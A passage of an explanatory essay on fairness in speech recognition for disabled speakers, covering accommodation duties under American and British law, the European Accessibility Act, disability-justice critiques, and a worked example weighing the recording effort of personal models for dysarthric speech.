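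American employers have a similar duty under Title I of the Americans with Disabilities Act, unless meeting it would cause undue hardship. According to *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software Algorithms*, issued in 2022 by the federal employment regulator, the EEOC, failing to provide a necessary accommodation is among the most common ways an employer's algorithmic tools could break the law. The document explained how existing requirements apply, so the duty doesn't depend on the guidance remaining in force. Title III requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes to their practices and communicate effectively with disabled customers, again with limits on the burden.

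*How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (Binns and Kirkham, 2021) gives the most detailed account of how such a duty would apply to AI. It covers Britain, whose law Binns and Kirkham regard as closely aligned with the UN convention. In their running example, an employer uses software to score video interviews, and an applicant has a speech impairment. The applicant must show a substantial disadvantage compared with people who are not disabled. The employer must then find and take reasonable steps to remove that disadvantage. A step can be reasonable even if it only has a prospect of working.

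British law also lets organisations treat disabled people more favourably than others, but mostly forbids such treatment based on race or sex. Binns and Kirkham suggest that the employer might discount the software's score for an applicant with a speech impairment, though data-protection law limits this when no human takes part in the decision. A company can likewise set a voice assistant to wait longer before it stops listening to people who stutter, without the risk that fluent customers will sue for the same treatment.

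In Britain, the duty to make adjustments is anticipatory for services, so a business has to think about disabled customers before any of them complains. A bank with an automated phone line should therefore expect callers who can't say their date of birth on demand. The keypad option that the charity STAMMA recommends looks like the sort of adjustment the duty was meant to cover.

But Binns and Kirkham think the duty probably doesn't oblige a company to provide an alternative to a service that is inherently AI. An airline that sells tickets through a voice bot would have to offer another way to buy one, but the maker of a dictation app would probably not have to supply a human typist. It is less clear whether the app maker would have to offer a setting for slower speech or a personalized model, since either would leave it selling the same service.

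The organisation also chooses the adjustment. British courts have accepted moving an employee to another job against the employee's wishes. D.K., the Deaf tax worker in the American complaint against Intuit, says the company moved her from phone calls to text chat after its software misrecognised her words. A British employer might well be able to count such a move as an adjustment without fixing the software, which would continue to misrecognise other speakers.

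Asking for an adjustment usually means disclosing a disability, which can lead to discrimination. Trewin cites a field experiment in which applicants who disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome in a cover letter got 26% fewer positive replies from employers, although neither condition was likely to affect the work. Individuals also have to enforce their rights themselves, and may have to pay the other side's legal costs if they lose a case against a British business.

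Buyl and colleagues considered whether software could make the adjustments itself. They found this hard because disabled people differ so much and because the law gives no clear figures for what is reasonable, such as how much the employer should spend or how much the limitation matters for the job. They see more promise in software that suggests accommodations to a human recruiter, but note that human intervention is expensive and not necessarily better.

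### What accessibility law adds

Accessibility rules apply to a product before anyone buys it, whereas an accommodation is a change made for a particular person who needs it. The European Accessibility Act, an EU directive from 2019, has applied since 28 June 2025 to smartphones, computers, cash machines, online shops, consumer banking and some other products and services. A covered product that takes spoken input must have at least one way to operate it that doesn't require any vocal sound. One that requires manual operation must also offer an alternative to fine motor control.

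Very small service companies are exempt from these rules, and others can argue that a change would fundamentally alter the product or impose a disproportionate burden. Some equipment and contracts from before the deadline can also stay in use for years.

The directive sets no maximum error rate for speech recognition. A phone can comply even if its assistant gets half the words wrong for people with severe dysarthria, because it has a touchscreen. The requirement for an alternative to speech protects somebody who stutters and is trying to use a ticket machine, but it does much less for people whose hands and speech are both impaired. They should get another input method, such as a switch or an eye tracker, but the directive doesn't require speech recognition that works for them.

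### Who decides what the software is for

Bennett and Keyes (2019) argue in *What is the Point of Fairness?* that fairness is the wrong goal for disabled people, though better than doing nothing. One of their examples is software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and movements. Doctors already miss autism in girls and in some ethnic minorities, so a fairness researcher would add those children to the training data. They reply that more accurate software would still strengthen psychiatrists' power to decide who counts as autistic, and that an early diagnosis may bring harmful treatment as well as support.

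The argument also applies to speech. If Intuit had fixed the software that checked whether D.K. was following her script, the company would have monitored her accurately, but whether it should score workers by machine at all would still be unresolved. Bennett and Keyes also object, following the ethicist Anna Lauren Hoffmann, that fairness deals with one trait at a time. D.K. is both Deaf and Pawnee, and a test that compares deaf with hearing speakers, and then Native American with white speakers, could miss a problem that affects only deaf Native American speakers.

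Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022), in *Definition drives design*, explain why developers may not notice such choices. Given the same brief, a team that sees disability as a medical condition will build different software from a team that sees it as a barrier in the environment, and each may think its definition is common sense. For people who stutter, the first team might build an app that coaches them to sound fluent, and the second a recogniser that waits for them to finish.

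*Cripping AI* applies this criticism to stuttering in detail. Tang and colleagues borrow the verb from disability scholars who have reclaimed "crip", a slur, to challenge ideas of what is normal. They object to treating fluency, speed and efficiency as marks of a capable speaker. They quote Christopher Constantino, a speech therapist who stutters: "Our pauses, hesitations, and silences carry semantic weight". On this view, software that removes the pauses without notice changes the message.

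Tang and colleagues propose that people who stutter help choose the recording tasks, write the labelling rules and judge the results in the situations they care about, such as video meetings. They also want audits to separate types of stuttering, because repetitions and blocks cause different failures and a single error rate for "people who stutter" describes neither. They warn that listening to one's own stutter to label it can be distressing, which a developer should count as part of the work.

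Simson and colleagues reply to critics of the fairness approach that fairness research can still detect bias and its causes. The evidence on speech recognition supports them on this point. Apple's researchers compared how often a voice assistant cut off people who stutter and other users, and could then work out how much longer it needed to wait. Tang and colleagues also rely on audits, so the dispute is less about whether to measure than about who chooses what to measure and what happens when the results look good.

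The justice view is less useful for deciding trade-offs. A developer who follows it by asking disabled people what they want still has to decide what to do when they disagree, as people who stutter do about verbatim captions. A setting that lets each user choose would solve this case, but not a disagreement over whether to sell the recogniser to a company that scores job interviews.

### Five hundred phrases

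Suppose a dictation program has a word error rate of 5% for a typical user and 40% for a woman with dysarthria. After she records 500 phrases to train a personal model, her error rate also falls to 5%. Is the program then treating her fairly, even though the typical user got the same accuracy without this extra work?

If each phrase takes 15 seconds, including the pause before the next, the recording takes a little over two hours, and much longer if her speech muscles tire and she needs rests. If she dictates 1,000 words a day and needs five seconds to correct each mistake, her correction time falls from 33 minutes a day to four, and within five days she has saved as much time as she spent recording. If she only speaks 50 words of commands a day, saving that much time takes nearly three months. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the model does as well in daily use as it did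 in testing, which personal models often don't.

The program passes the group-fairness rule because the gap is zero, but the rule ignores effort. The program would fail if the auditor tested both users on the first day, when the gap is 35 points, so the result depends on when the test happens. An auditor could fix this by comparing users after equal effort, or by counting recording time as a burden along with errors. *Measuring justice in machine learning (2020)* concerns the related mistake of counting what people receive but ignoring how differently they can use it. In the example, both users received the same program, but one also had to do two hours of work.

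Legally, the personal model looks like a good accommodation under certain conditions. Since the organisation has the duty to remove the disadvantage, an employer should presumably let an employee record the 500 phrases in paid time and give her any help she needs. She also needs another way to do her job until the model is ready. The model would not help an applicant with an interview in a few days, who needs typed answers or a human interviewer. Because the employer may choose among adjustments that work, an employee who would prefer a typist might still be given the personal model.

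Tang and colleagues acknowledge that speech recognition models personalized to each user improve accuracy, but warn that relying on them too much shifts responsibility onto disabled users and draws attention away from more basic fixes. Newman-Griffis and colleagues make the same complaint about assistive AI in general.

The more basic repair would be a better general model, which could also take less of speakers' time. If 1,000 people each spent two hours on recordings for a personal model, they would spend about 2,000 hours in total. The training set for the 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge had 290 hours of audio, which would be 870 hours of work even if each hour took speakers three hours to produce. The winning model more than halved Whisper's errors for speakers who were not in its training data. A company can pay the people who record a shared collection, and each later user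 starts with a better recogniser.

That doesn't make personal models unfair in themselves. Many people with severe dysarthria will need one however good the general model becomes, and withholding it for the sake of equal effort would leave them without usable speech recognition. Giving these users the same error rate as everyone else in return for extra effort is better than leaving them with a higher one, but it still isn't equal treatment. Developers should therefore keep the recording session as short as they can, and should not use personal models as an excuse to stop improving the general one.

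### What developers would report

Each view would have a developer publish different things.

| View | What to publish | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | Median and mean WER by condition and severity, with the number of speakers; the share of commands cut off | An average that hides the most severely affected speakers |
| Accommodation | Ways to do the same task without speech; recording time needed for a personal model; how many requests for adjustments the company met, and how quickly | A remedy that exists only on paper |
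| Disability justice | Which decisions disabled people made, and on what pay; whether customers use the transcripts to score or monitor people; who controls the recordings | Accurate software put to a use that its speakers reject |

Trewin says developers should report whether disabled people took part in data collection, design and testing, what the fairness tests found, what the company did about the results, and which groups the product is known to serve badly. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* also calls for benchmarks that developers can run before release, and for systems whose decisions people can check and override.

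Some of this would be hard. A small company won't find fifty people with severe dysarthria, and a table with two speakers in a cell may identify them. Recording time is much easier to measure, because the software that collects the phrases can also time the session. Recording time should appear next to an error rate measured in conversation, because a forecast based on set phrases can be far too optimistic, as it was for users of Google's Relate app.
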